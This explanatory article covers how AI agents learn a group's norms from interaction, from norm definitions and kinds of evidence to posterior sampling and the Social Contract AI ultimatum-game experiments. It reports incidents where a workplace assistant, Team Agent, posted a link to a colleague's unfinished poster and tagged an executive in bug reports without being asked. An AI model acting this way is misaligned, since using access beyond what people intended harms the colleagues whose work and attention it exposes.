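# Learning a group's norms and preferences from ongoing interaction with its members

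## What it means to learn a group's norms from its members

Learning a group's norms from its members is a problem in the design of artificial agents. An agent that serves many people at once, such as a chat assistant or a robot in a nursing home, has to behave in ways those people find acceptable, but most of their standards are unwritten. The agent can try to learn them by acting, seeing how people respond, and revising its estimate of what they expect. Researchers in several fields have worked on parts of this problem, some of them long before language models could be used in chats.

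Workplace group chats show why a group's norms are hard to learn. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced an assistant that joins channels in Slack, a workplace messaging service, as a member of the team. Everyone in a channel shares the same assistant, which gathers context by following the conversation and, with one setting switched on, speaks up without a prompt. Anthropic describes this context as mainly knowledge of the work, which differs from knowledge of how people in the channel expect one another to behave. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) collected accounts of an assistant that often got those expectations wrong. They interviewed 17 people on 11 teams at a large technology company, where an assistant known as Team Agent worked with more than 20 teams over five months. The interviewees described concrete incidents, but the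 researchers chose them for the spread of their opinions, so the interviews don't show how common each complaint was.

One interviewee had an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder. When somebody asked in the chat how it was going, the interviewee replied that it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. Team Agent had permission to open the file, but it could not tell from that permission that the author wanted to decide when colleagues saw the poster.

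### Norms, preferences and habits

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and back with approval or sanctions. A sanction is any response that penalises a violation, from a fine or exclusion to silence or a rebuke. A preference is what one person would choose or rank higher, whether or not others expect it. A habit is something people do regularly without anyone demanding it. If an assistant shares someone's draft and the author complains, the complaint alone doesn't show whether the assistant broke a norm or went against a preference. It broke a norm if the whole team holds that drafts stay with their author until the author shows them, and it went against a preference if only this author minds.

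Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm more exactly as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction ("prevalence") and demand that others follow it ("normative demand"). Queueing to order coffee is a norm because people both do it and demand it of each other. Putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it but don't require it of each other.

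The chat also has regularities that, like taking milk in coffee, are not norms. Suppose everyone on the team posts a first message at about nine because that is when they start work, but nobody would object if a colleague started at eleven. An assistant that only counted messages would find this regularity stronger than almost any other in the log, and it would annoy people if it began to nudge latecomers.

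Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm because a community might keep a norm so well that nobody ever has to punish a breach. A learner may therefore find no rebukes in a team's log for the norms the team keeps best.

A norm can also exist without matching what anyone privately wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe others think people ought to (a normative expectation). Either expectation can be wrong. The encyclopedia cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords were. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

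In a group chat, every member may find the stream of congratulatory emoji tedious but keep adding to it, because each supposes that the others would take silence as a snub. An assistant that asked each member privately what they liked would conclude that congratulations are unwelcome, while one that watched what members expect of each other would conclude that they are compulsory. The first would be right about the members' preferences, and the second about the group's norm. Identifying a norm also doesn't show that it is good, since some norms are harmful and others are unpopular with the people who maintain them.

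### What the agent has to represent

Malle and colleagues treat a norm as a relation between an action A and a context C, written D(A, C). The value of D runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is a prohibition, 0.5 a permission and 1 a prescription. Values in between represent degrees of demand, like the difference between "frowned upon" and "forbidden". In the chat, to use invented numbers, posting a link to a finished document when a colleague asks for it might have a value of 0.9, posting a link to somebody's draft 0.1, and sending the same draft to its own author 0.5.

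The action is the same, or nearly the same, in the last two cases, and the context makes the difference. Context includes the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. Malle and colleagues report preliminary research in which people stated the prescriptions for everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of those norms were specific to the scene. A rule that an assistant learns in the engineering channel may therefore not apply in the managers' channel.

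In 2019 they thought recognising such contexts was largely beyond artificial agents. By 2026, Team Agent could partly do this. It noticed two people monopolising a 1,500-person channel and suggested they move to a thread, and an onlooker approved. But it also mistook a lively discussion for a conflict and offered to book a meeting. Nobody wanted the meeting, and one person had to decline the offer.

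Besides the value of D, the agent needs an estimate of prevalence, because either can be high while the other is low. People may go on demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do, and nearly all of them may do something they demand only mildly, if it benefits them. One proposal that Malle and colleagues mention folds prevalence into the estimate of D, as the width of a confidence interval around it. This is compact, but it seems to conflate a norm that half the team ignores with a norm for which the assistant has very little evidence so far.

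Degrees of demand also let the agent choose between conflicting norms. When the colleague asked about the poster, the norm of answering questions conflicted with the norm of leaving drafts to their authors. An agent with a value for each norm can take the action that violates the weaker one. Malle and colleagues object that most learning methods produce no such values. An agent that has learned only which reply earns the most reward can't recognise that two norms conflict or explain its choice to an irritated colleague.

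### What counts as evidence

An assistant can mostly observe only what members do. Behaviour is good evidence of how common a practice is, but weak evidence that the group requires it. It is weakest for prohibitions, because complying with one usually leaves nothing to observe. For example, Team Agent tagged a team's vice-president in 16 bug reports. The engineers presumably hadn't made a habit of this, but a missing tag looks the same whether tagging an executive is forbidden, pointless, or has never come up.

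When a behaviour does occur, it can be hard to tell whether it reflects a norm or a shared desire. Malle and colleagues compare people eating ice cream at the beach with people standing in line to buy it. Standing in line is more uniform than eating, goes against each person's desire to order at once, and benefits others. All three are signs of a norm. Similarly, if everyone on a team spends 15 minutes on Friday writing a handover note that only helps whoever is on duty on Monday, a norm explains this better than a shared enjoyment of writing notes.

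Sometimes a group's behaviour suggests that a norm doesn't exist when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and inferred that no norm required sharing, even though that norm was why people hunted alone.

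Members also say what they expect, though less often than one might suppose. Their instructions are the most direct evidence of a group's norms, and the wording shows how strong the demand is, but instructions nearly always leave out the context in which they apply. A member of one team told Team Agent to stop responding so much, and it agreed. The member could have meant fewer messages, shorter ones, or none unless somebody asks, and had no way to tell what the assistant had stored.

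Sanctions are the best evidence that a demand exists, because people seldom rebuke each other over mere habits. What they leave unclear is the offence. An engineering lead told Team Agent to "stop talking" in a channel that the whole team could read. The assistant might have posted too often, or in the wrong channel, or at a bad moment. (It sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback in private next time, which is a view about the lead's manners and no help with its own.)

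Attribution is even harder when the offence is a failure to act. In *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010) simulated a restaurant in which a waiter yells when a customer arrives, orders, eats, pays and leaves without tipping. An observer who doesn't know about tipping has to work out which of the many things the customer didn't do caused the yelling.

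Sanctions are also a limited source of evidence about norms because they appear only after a violation, and they are rarer in groups where compliance is high. Praise adds little evidence, because people tend to reserve it for behaviour that goes beyond the norm and rarely thank a colleague for, say, not posting someone else's draft.

Finally, members can rate the agent, with a score, a thumbs-up or a comment on what it just did. Ratings are evidence about the agent itself, which matters because people may hold it to different standards than they hold each other to. One of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees remarked that people would take the time to help a struggling junior colleague but would ask what a struggling agent was for. So an assistant that copies the humans around it can still make mistakes. An emoji reaction from a colleague signals that somebody has noticed a message or taken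 care of it, but people were unsure what the same emoji meant when it came from Team Agent.

A rating, though, records one member's reaction to one act. Some interviewees trusted Team Agent more because it was chatty, while others couldn't bear the chattiness. Averaging their scores would mix these preferences together, and the group might not share a norm at all.

Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone will not make an agent competent, because people's behaviour reveals too little about what is prohibited and their sanctions reveal too little about what is prescribed. They recommend that designers give the agent a starting set of norms for its role and community, which it then updates from instruction, observation and approval, asking for advice when it is unsure. The starting set can be modest. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, for example, describes training the model in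 advance to follow a conversation among several people and decide when to keep quiet. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives July 9, 2026 as the start of the pilot's wind-down.

### Acting, observing, updating

An agent that learns while it serves repeatedly acts, observes how people respond, and updates its estimates of what they want. Suppose the assistant in the chat has three guesses about unprompted summaries: the team never wants them, wants them only in threads, or wants them only once a discussion is over. It posts one in a thread while people are still talking. Two members reply to it and nobody complains. The assistant now considers the second guess more likely and the other two less likely, and it uses these new estimates to choose its next action.

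The assistant's actions affect what it can learn. If it falls silent for good after the lead's rebuke, it will never find out which of the possible offences the lead had in mind, and it may go on avoiding something the team would have liked. If it tests each possibility in turn, it will find out, but the tests will burden the team. Malle and colleagues would rather not have agents experiment on people at all. Qadri and colleagues' interviews give a practical reason for care, since one user learned early on not to trust Team Agent and began to ignore it. A user who ignores the assistant gives it little evidence to learn from. Another team first gave Team Agent low-stakes tasks inside its own chat, as one would with a new hire, so that mistakes were easy to correct. The assistant's presence can also alter the behaviour it is learning from. One interviewee suspected that the team had been using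 its chat less since Team Agent arrived.

Computer scientists call this online learning, in which the agent repeatedly acts, observes and updates. "Online" doesn't refer to the internet here, so a cafeteria robot with no network connection learns online if it adjusts to diners' reactions as it goes. In offline learning, the agent learns from a dataset that was collected beforehand and doesn't depend on what the agent does. A program that moderates an internet community may have learned this way. An assistant could do both, by studying a year of old messages before it joins a group's chat and then revising its conclusions once it can take part.

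### Where the question came from

Research on multi-agent systems, in which many software agents interact, took up norms as a way of keeping such systems orderly. Savarimuthu and colleagues observed in 2010 that most of this work assumed that an agent already knew the norms, from a leader or an institution that prescribed them. Few researchers had asked how a newcomer, an agent that enters an established group without knowing its norms, could infer them. (Later tests put language models in the same position, as newcomers who must work out hidden norms.)

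Their own design has the agent store its personal norms separately from the group norms it infers. The agent re-examines the group norms at intervals and deletes one when, for instance, it finds no more evidence of sanctions. This rule lets the agent keep up with a changing society. But if Malle and colleagues are right about well-kept norms, the agent might also delete a norm that everyone has started to obey, because such a norm produces no sanctions either.

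A second line of work is inverse reinforcement learning, inferring the goals or rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell gave algorithms for it in 2000. Malle and colleagues point out that, as a method for learning norms, it does not distinguish actions that benefit the person from actions that benefit the community, or norms for everyone from norms for some, without further enrichment. For example, an agent watching a classroom would infer that the teacher was breaking the rules, because the teacher constantly does what the others don't.

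The third source is dissatisfaction with written rules for language-model assistants. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, steers an assistant with a list of principles written in advance. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) objected that such a list may reflect the preferences of the people who wrote it, and that it is hard to know how well a principle will work when a request is ambiguous or unlike anything in training. They proposed giving the assistant one fixed principle, to find out the group's norms or preferences, and having it infer the rest from interactions. They tested this method, also called Social Contract AI, in simulations of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a pot of money. The assistant had to infer the policy behind the simulated users' offers.

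The paper refers to "norms or preferences" and models both as a single policy that users share. This is harmless for simulated players, because they have no private tastes behind the policy. The colleagues who find their emoji tedious do have private tastes, so an assistant that serves them has to decide whether it is trying to learn their norms or their preferences.

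## The learning problem stated formally, and how it differs from a fixed dataset

The usual mathematics represents both a group's norms and its members' preferences as a reward function that the agent doesn't know. In an appendix, Fränken and colleagues build a model around this function, then ask how an agent could learn it, first by watching people and then by taking part.

### The contextual Markov decision process

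A Markov decision process is the standard model of a sequence of choices. It has a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions the agent can take. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. For a language-model assistant, states and actions are both text, roughly what people have written and what the assistant replies.

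A single Markov decision process can't describe a group chat, where norms differ from channel to channel, so Fränken and colleagues use a contextual Markov decision process. Interaction is divided into episodes, such as one thread or one round of a game. Each episode starts with a context drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The context describes the task in words and may include numbers about the task and the users. The rewards, the transitions and the first state can depend on it. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) expresses this as a function that assigns an ordinary decision process to every context.

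The agent needs a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for every combination of state and context. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Because the expected reward is an average over contexts, a policy can score well while handling a rare context badly. The fixed distribution of contexts is also a simplifying assumption. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) drops it and allows contexts to arrive in any order. This is closer to what happens in an office, where a product launch can fill every channel with the same kind of thread for a week.

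In the ultimatum game, the agent knows from the context whether it is making an offer or answering one. Fränken and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the rules of the game, so only the reward function is uncertain. The chat assistant is in a similar position if it knows how Slack works but not what its colleagues will tolerate.

Like Malle and colleagues' D(A, C), a reward function assigns a number to an action in a context. But rewards add up over an episode, so a large enough reward at one step can offset a norm violation at another.

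### Learning by watching

In the offline version, the agent only reads a record of people playing. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the missing reward function from that record and the other parts of the decision process, which it must already know. Researchers often alternate this step with ordinary reinforcement learning, which computes the best policy for the reward inferred so far, and call the combination apprenticeship learning.

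Behaviour alone never determines the reward function. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any record of behaviour. The Bayesian version deals with this by starting from a list of candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability. It also requires the probability of each kind of behaviour under each candidate.

Take two candidate norms for how a group's members answer offers in the ultimatum game, "accept any offer" and "reject low offers", and give each a probability of one half. Members accept an even split under both. They accept an offer of 20% of the pot with probability 0.9 under "accept any offer" and 0.2 under "reject low offers". (All the numbers are invented.)

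| What the agent sees | Probability under "accept any offer" | Probability under "reject low offers" | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, accepted | 1 | 1 | 50:50 |
| 20% offer, accepted | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82:18 |
| 20% offer, rejected | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11:89 |

For the last row, multiplying each prior probability of 0.5 by the probability of a rejection gives 0.05 and 0.40. Dividing both by their sum, 0.45, gives 0.11 and 0.89.

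The agent learns nothing from even splits, however many it sees. This is a problem because a group that does reject low offers tends to produce a record of even splits, since people don't make low offers when they expect a refusal.

An observer could learn more from the record by asking why nobody offers less than half. The observer would also have to assume something about how members choose what to offer, and generosity alone would explain the same offers.

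### Learning by taking part

In the online version the agent makes offers itself. Fränken and colleagues base it on posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave the method's first performance guarantee for Markov decision processes. The contextual form runs in a loop:

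1. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate norm.
2. Before each episode it draws one candidate at random, using its current probabilities.
3. It computes the policy that would be best, in every context, if that candidate were true.
4. A context and a first state arrive. The agent follows the policy to the end of the episode and records the states, its actions and the rewards.
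5. It adds the record to its history, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the agent makes offers on behalf of a member, the pot is $10, and the reward is whatever that member gets to keep. An even split earns the member $5 under both norms. A 20% offer leaves the member $8 if the other player accepts, so it is worth $7.20 on average under "accept any offer" and $1.60 under "reject low offers". The best policy is to offer 20% if the group accepts any offer and half if it rejects low ones.

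In the first episode the agent is equally likely to draw either norm. Suppose it draws "accept any offer", offers $2, and the other player refuses. The odds are now 11:89, so it will draw "accept any offer" in about one episode in nine. After a second refusal this falls to one in 65, and after a third to one in 513. The agent tests a norm about as often as the evidence warrants, so tests of an unlikely norm become rare but never stop completely.

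### Why the policy changes between episodes

Under Bayes' rule, the agent could update after every message instead of waiting for the end of an episode, and it could draw a new candidate each time. Fränken and colleagues advise against this because frequent switching makes the agent's behaviour volatile and slows learning.

The reason is that some tests take several steps. To test the guess that the team wants summaries only once a discussion is over, the chat assistant has to stay silent until the end and then post one. If its three guesses are equally likely and it redraws after each message, it has a one-in-three chance each time of drawing the guess that favours threads and posting straight away. It would stay silent through ten messages less than 2% of the time.

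Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) give the extreme case in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. An agent starts in the middle of a long row of positions, with a reward at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. If the agent draws one guess about which end has the reward and keeps it, it walks to that end and learns the answer in a single episode. If it redraws its guess at every step, it wanders back and forth and needs roughly 2^N episodes before it can expect a reward, where N is the number of steps to either end. For ten steps, that is about a thousand episodes.

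Committing to a policy also has a drawback. When the engineering lead told Team Agent to "stop talking", an assistant that held its policy until the end of the thread would have kept talking. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) avoids this problem with seed sampling, in which the agent draws its random numbers once and keeps them while the posterior changes. This shows that the harm comes from redrawing the numbers, not from updating the posterior.

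In a simple version with two candidates, the agent draws one number between 0 and 1, say 0.3, and follows "accept any offer" while its probability is above that number. The agent follows it when the probability is 0.5. If a refusal lowers the probability to 0.11, the agent immediately switches to the other candidate, but it never switches without new evidence.

An assistant's designers would also have to decide, more or less by judgement, whether an episode is a thread, a day or a project. A round of the ultimatum game has an obvious end, but a channel that people use all day does not. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) calls the length of episodes the main challenge in designing such an algorithm.

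### Many users at once

An assistant usually serves many people in parallel. Fränken and colleagues count this as an advantage because every copy of the agent adds to one shared history, so each user benefits from what other users' copies have learned.

If ten copies play the first round together, each draws its own candidate, so about five of them make a low offer. If the group rejects low offers, the likely result is four refusals and one acceptance, which raises the odds for "reject low offers" from even to about 910 to 1 in a single round. But five members have lost an average of $3.40 each before any copy could learn from another. A single agent playing ten rounds in turn would learn more slowly but would probably make fewer low offers, because it could react to the first refusal.

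The copies also have to try different things. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy compared seed sampling with an "optimistic" method, in which every agent acts on the most favourable model that the data still allow, so agents with the same data all make the same choice. In a simulation with ten paths of unknown value, the optimistic method needed 100,000 agents to reach the average performance that seed sampling reached with 100. In a harder search for the best route through a network, agents that drew a new model at every step did much worse than the optimistic ones, which kept to their plans.

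*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar pattern for balancing a pole on a cart, where adding agents helped quickly with seed sampling and slowly or not at all with the alternatives. In all these simulations, the agents faced copies of one environment, and *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that seed sampling assumes this. The assumption would not hold for ten teams with different norms, because each team would provide evidence about its own norms rather than a shared set.

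### What differs from a fixed dataset

It is tempting to think that an agent learns more from an interaction by taking part in it. It doesn't, or at least not through Bayes' rule. Give the online agent's complete log to an offline learner with the same prior and the same probabilities for each response, and the two end up with the same posterior:

P(norm | log) ∝ P(norm) × P(response 1 | offer 1, norm) × P(response 2 | offer 2, norm) × …

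The agent's choice of offers doesn't appear in the formula. It chose them from its past record and a random draw, and neither depends on which norm is true once the record is given, so that factor is equal under both candidates and cancels. (It wouldn't cancel if members who know the norm had chosen the offers, which is why their reluctance to offer less than half might count as evidence.)

Unlike with a fixed dataset, the data the agent sees depend on its own actions. At 50:50 odds, a 20% offer is worth $4.40 on average, less than the certain $5 from an even split. A "greedy" agent, one that always takes the action with the best average on present evidence, will therefore offer half. The other player accepts, the odds stay at 50:50, and the agent keeps offering half forever. If the group would in fact accept any offer, this costs the agent $2.20 a round, or $220 after a hundred rounds, and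 it never finds out. Russo and colleagues also saw greedy agents get stuck in simulations with three actions that paid off 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Some agents had early luck with a worse action and stayed with it.

Posterior sampling avoids this trap, but it only takes actions that would be best under some candidate norm. Russo and colleagues describe a problem in which one action never earns the most but immediately reveals the answer, and posterior sampling never takes it. Asking people is often such an action. If a question always takes a little of the team's attention, then under every candidate norm the best policy is to act without asking, so an agent that uses posterior sampling will try the norms on its colleagues one by one. An agent that follows Malle and colleagues' advice to ask when unsure needs a different rule that assigns value to the information itself.

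The agent's mistakes also affect real users. An offline learner can misread a log many times before anybody acts on its conclusions, but an online agent's wrong draw costs $3.40 to a member who didn't volunteer for the experiment. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, points out that an agent in the world can't return to an earlier situation and try something else. Once Team Agent had posted the link to the poster, it could not undo that and see how the poster's author would have liked a more discreet reply.

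A fixed dataset describes the group at the time of collection. An online agent keeps receiving new evidence, so it can notice that the group has changed, but only if its model allows for change. The decision process above doesn't, because its reward function is fixed. Behdin and colleagues name four sources of shift after deployment: the effects of the agent's own actions, changes in its surroundings, changes in what people want from it, and situations that never came up in training.

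The last difference is how success is measured. An offline learner succeeds if its final estimate is accurate. An online learner is usually judged by its regret, the reward it lost by not knowing the true norm from the start. Regret is the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policy the agent used, both under the true norm, summed over episodes. An agent can have low regret without knowing the norm, if the candidate norms it can't tell apart call for the same action. It can also reach an accurate estimate but have high regret, if it lost a lot of reward while experimenting.

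In the example, posterior sampling has an expected regret of $1.40 in the first round. It has a one-quarter chance of making a low offer to a group that rejects low offers, which loses $3.40, and a one-quarter chance of offering half to a group that would have accepted less, which loses $2.20.

Osband and colleagues' proof calculates this number in a second way. Before each episode, the true norm and the drawn norm have the same probabilities, given the history. So the regret equals, on average, the difference between what the agent expects to earn under the norm it drew and what its offer is actually worth under the true norm. Here the two differ only when the agent makes a low offer to a group that rejects low offers. The agent expected $7.20, but the offer was worth $1.60. This case has a probability of one quarter, so the average difference is a quarter of $5.60, which is again $1.40.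 The agent can therefore keep losing money, on average, only if it keeps being surprised, and each surprise changes the posterior.

From this they derived a limit on expected regret that grows roughly as τS√(AT), where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Because the limit grows with the square root of T, it only doubles when T is four times as large, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, tightened the limit to about √(SAH³K), for K episodes of H steps in which the rules may differ from step to step. Their result holds for any prior, and over many episodes no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

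These guarantees are weaker than they sound for an assistant in a chat. They assume one true model that stays fixed, an exact posterior and exact planning. They are also averages over the prior, so the agent can still learn inefficiently in particular cases, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. If the states are all possible messages, S is so large that the limit has no practical use. Learning is feasible only because the agent considers a short list of norms. If the group's real norm isn't on that list, the proof fails at its first step, because the true norm and the drawn norm no longer have the same probabilities.

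### "Online" preference tuning

Developers of language models use "online" differently. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so its answers score higher. The tuning is offline if the answers come from a fixed collection. It is "online" or "iterated" if the language model writes new answers during training and raters or the reward model judge them.

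This is partly online learning as defined here, because the model's own outputs select the data. But paid raters, or a program that predicts their ratings, stand in for the people the assistant will serve. The raters don't belong to the team whose drafts the assistant may share, don't depend on its answers, and can't sanction it. A bad answer wastes some computing and a rater's time. A frozen reward model can't provide new information about the group, however often the language model queries it, because everything it contains came from the earlier comparisons. The developers care about the quality of the finished model, not how well it performed during training.

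After release, the model usually doesn't change. Behdin and colleagues call this "train-then-fix" and observe that most language-model providers train on static datasets and release new models every few months. The boundary between this and online learning isn't perfectly sharp, since a company that retrains on its users' reactions every month is learning online with very long episodes. An assistant can also learn online without retraining if it writes down what it has learned about a team and reads its notes before the next thread. Fränken and colleagues' assistant works roughly like this, with a written principle in place of an explicit posterior.

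### Six assumptions

The worked example is easy because it relies on six assumptions. Real groups can violate any of them, and the same invented numbers illustrate what goes wrong when they do.

1. The group has one norm. Suppose instead that half the members accept any offer and half reject low ones. The group then accepts 55% of low offers, which fits neither candidate. A few thousand answers would nevertheless leave the posterior almost certain of "reject low offers", because Bayes' rule picks the better of the two bad explanations and has no way to report that the group is split.

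2. The users are interchangeable, so that one member's answer is evidence about the others. Differences that the context records, such as a member's role, do no harm. Those it leaves out do. If one member complains about everything, an agent that pools the complaints will attribute that person's temper to the whole group.

3. The norm is stable. After three refusals the agent makes a low offer in only one round out of 513. If the group then starts to accept low offers, the agent will play about 500 rounds, on average, before it makes the offer that could tell it so. Concept drift, a change over time in what the group counts as a violation, is hardest to notice for the agent that has learned the old norm best. Exploring more is not always the remedy, since Russo and colleagues note that when things change quickly the information may go stale before it has paid for itself.

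4. The agent knows how the norm shows in behaviour. The figures 0.9 and 0.2 do all the work in the example, and somebody has to supply them. Suppose that members who disapprove of low offers accept 60% of them anyway, because they need the money. The evidence then drifts slowly towards "accept any offer". The agent ends up making offers worth $4.80 on average when an even split would have brought $5, and it offends people as well.

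5. Feedback is honest and representative. A player who would happily accept $2 has a reason to refuse it. The refusal costs $2 once, and if it persuades the agent to offer half from then on, it earns the player an extra $3 in every later round. Even honest answers mislead if they come from the wrong sample, as when the members whom the assistant annoys most have stopped replying to it.

6. The agent doesn't influence the norm. If it offers half to everyone for months, members may come to regard half as their due and begin to refuse less, although they would have accepted $2 before it arrived. Its estimate would then be correct, but only because its own offers had created the norm.

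## Social Contract AI, an assistant that infers a group's principle in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a pot of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. According to Wikipedia's *Ultimatum game*, members of the same social group tend to offer half, and responders often reject offers below 30%. A responder who rejects a stingy offer gives up money to sanction the proposer. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing.

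Fränken and colleagues chose this game because it is simple but still captures much of how people negotiate. Each simulated user was a separate language model with a fixed instruction, such as "be selfish when making offers", and the assistant had to infer that instruction. The candidate norms here differ in what people offer, rather than in which offers they accept, as in the earlier example.

### Two language models and one short principle

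The assistant consists of two language models, a writer and an actor. (The paper's names for them are MetaLM and AssistantLM.) They go through a series of rounds, or epochs:

1. The actor starts with a random principle.
2. The users play the game with one another and with the actor, which follows its current principle.
3. The writer reads the record of these games, together with the principle the actor was following.
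4. The writer produces a new principle, meant to make the actor behave exactly as the users do.
5. The actor receives the new principle but not the record. The next games are played, they join the record, and the writer revises again.

In the paper's sample prompt, the proposer in two games between users keeps one of 52 apples and offers the other 51. The actor, whose principle is to put the well-being of others before its own, has offered all 52. The writer must decide whether this difference calls for a revision. It is instructed to keep the principle short, to cover both roles in the game, and to leave out the game, the amounts and the currency. So it has to write a maxim about how to treat other people, not a rule like "offer 98% of the apples".

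The design comes from Meta-Prompt, an earlier algorithm by Noah Goodman, one of the paper's authors. In Meta-Prompt, an assistant rewrites its own instructions for a single user. LangChain's *Meta-Prompt* documents an implementation and includes an example in which information is lost when the conversation is turned into instructions. A user asks for an argument for always eating pasta with olives, then complains that the first answer isn't a poem and that the second isn't "piratey" enough. The program condenses these complaints into an instruction to answer "in the form of a poem or pirate-speak". The user probably wanted both, and has to ask for a poem again in the next episode.

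A simpler design would give every user a separate copy of the assistant, adapted to that person alone. Fränken and colleagues reject it because it would serve individual preferences and never produce a norm that benefits the whole community. In the ultimatum game, for example, a copy that learned its user's wish to keep everything would pursue that wish at the responder's expense. The researchers didn't test the two designs against each other. The test would have shown little with users who all follow one policy, because separate copies would have learned the same thing, each from fewer games.

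### How a written principle replaces a draw from the posterior

Social Contract AI has no list of candidate norms and calculates no probabilities. Fränken and colleagues argue that it needs neither, as long as it can somehow draw from the posterior and act well on what it draws. They treat each principle the writer produces as one draw. If the record is ambiguous, the writer might sometimes produce "be fair" and sometimes "look after yourself", and how often it produced each would take the place of the agent's probabilities. A full draw would specify the rewards, the transitions and the starting state, which the principle condenses into what the actor needs to know.

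The argument relies on earlier research that interprets language models as doing something like Bayesian inference on their prompts. Nobody checked whether the writer's principles appeared with the right frequencies, and it is doubtful that they could, because the researchers ran the simulations at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each next word, and at 0 it takes the most probable one. The same record should then lead to the same principle every time, which makes the writer more like the greedy agent that always acts on its best guess. Runs could still end differently because the starting principle, the currency and the amount varied between them.

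### What the assistant learned

Every user and both parts of the assistant ran on gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Fränken and colleagues did 20 runs of each setting, with five epochs per run. In the main simulations, each epoch had eight games between users and two between the assistant and a user. The assistant made the offer in one of those two games and responded to an offer in the other. The researchers measured the share of the pot that each proposer offered. Users were instructed to be selfish, altruistic or fair. Selfish users offered nothing and altruistic users offered everything.

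When all the users had the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single revision. It had started near an even split, which GPT-4 tends to offer by default.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Before the first revision, the writer had already read eight games between users, and at temperature 0 the users hardly varied, so eight games contained little more information than one. The assistant also learned almost entirely by watching. In one of its own two games, it only saw another user's offer. Only the other game, where it made an offer and a user answered, resembled trial and error, and the paper doesn't report how users answered. So the result mainly shows that GPT-4 can describe a consistent pattern in a record and follow its own description. The researchers left noisy users for later work.

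In another version of the experiment, the assistant had less to observe, playing eight games against itself and two with users. It learned more slowly because games between two copies of the assistant contain no evidence about the users. An assistant that people use only in private chats would have much the same problem, since it rarely sees its users deal with one another.

In another test, 80% of the users were selfish and 20% altruistic. About 80% of the runs ended with a selfish principle and about 20% with an altruistic one. The shares of runs matched the shares of users similarly well in groups split 20:80 and 50:50. Fränken and colleagues conclude that the assistant can learn a distribution of policies, but they specify that it does so across runs.

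In an 80:20 group, the average offer over all runs is about 20% of the pot, but hardly any run produces an assistant that offers 20%. Most groups get an assistant that gives nothing, and a few get one that gives everything away. A real team would get only one assistant, so the average would be of no use to it. The match is also rough, since 16 selfish runs out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92%.

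The assistant's results also differ from what exact posterior sampling would produce if the agent assumed a single norm. Suppose the agent sees six selfish offers and two altruistic ones, and assumes that people with either policy make the opposite offer 5% of the time (again an invented figure). Each selfish offer multiplies the odds of "selfish" by 19, and each altruistic offer divides them by 19. The odds end up at 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1, so the agent would act selfishly in practically every run. The assistant's results look more like those of an agent that picks one member at random and copies that person. The researchers suggest that a later version could learn several policies within a run.

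### From dollars to medicine

The assistant did worse when the goods changed. After it learned a selfish policy from games about dollars, Fränken and colleagues tested it on grams of medicine. It still made selfish offers in dollars, but its offers of medicine depended strongly on its prior, which the researchers had arbitrarily set to altruistic. In one example where they asked for reasons, the assistant offered 8 of 48 dollars but 22 of 33 litres of baby formula, and explained that infants need the formula. Much larger amounts than in training, such as two billion, had a similar effect.

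Whether this counts as an error depends on what the group would have done with medicine. The simulated users' instruction made no exception for it, so the assistant failed to learn their full policy. In a human group, the assistant might well have been right. Norms depend so much on context that a newcomer who had only watched colleagues bargain over dollars would have no good reason to think they treat medicine the same way. The writer couldn't note that the principle might not apply to medicine, because it was instructed not to mention currencies. In terms of Malle and colleagues' D(A, C), it had to estimate the demand for an action without the context.

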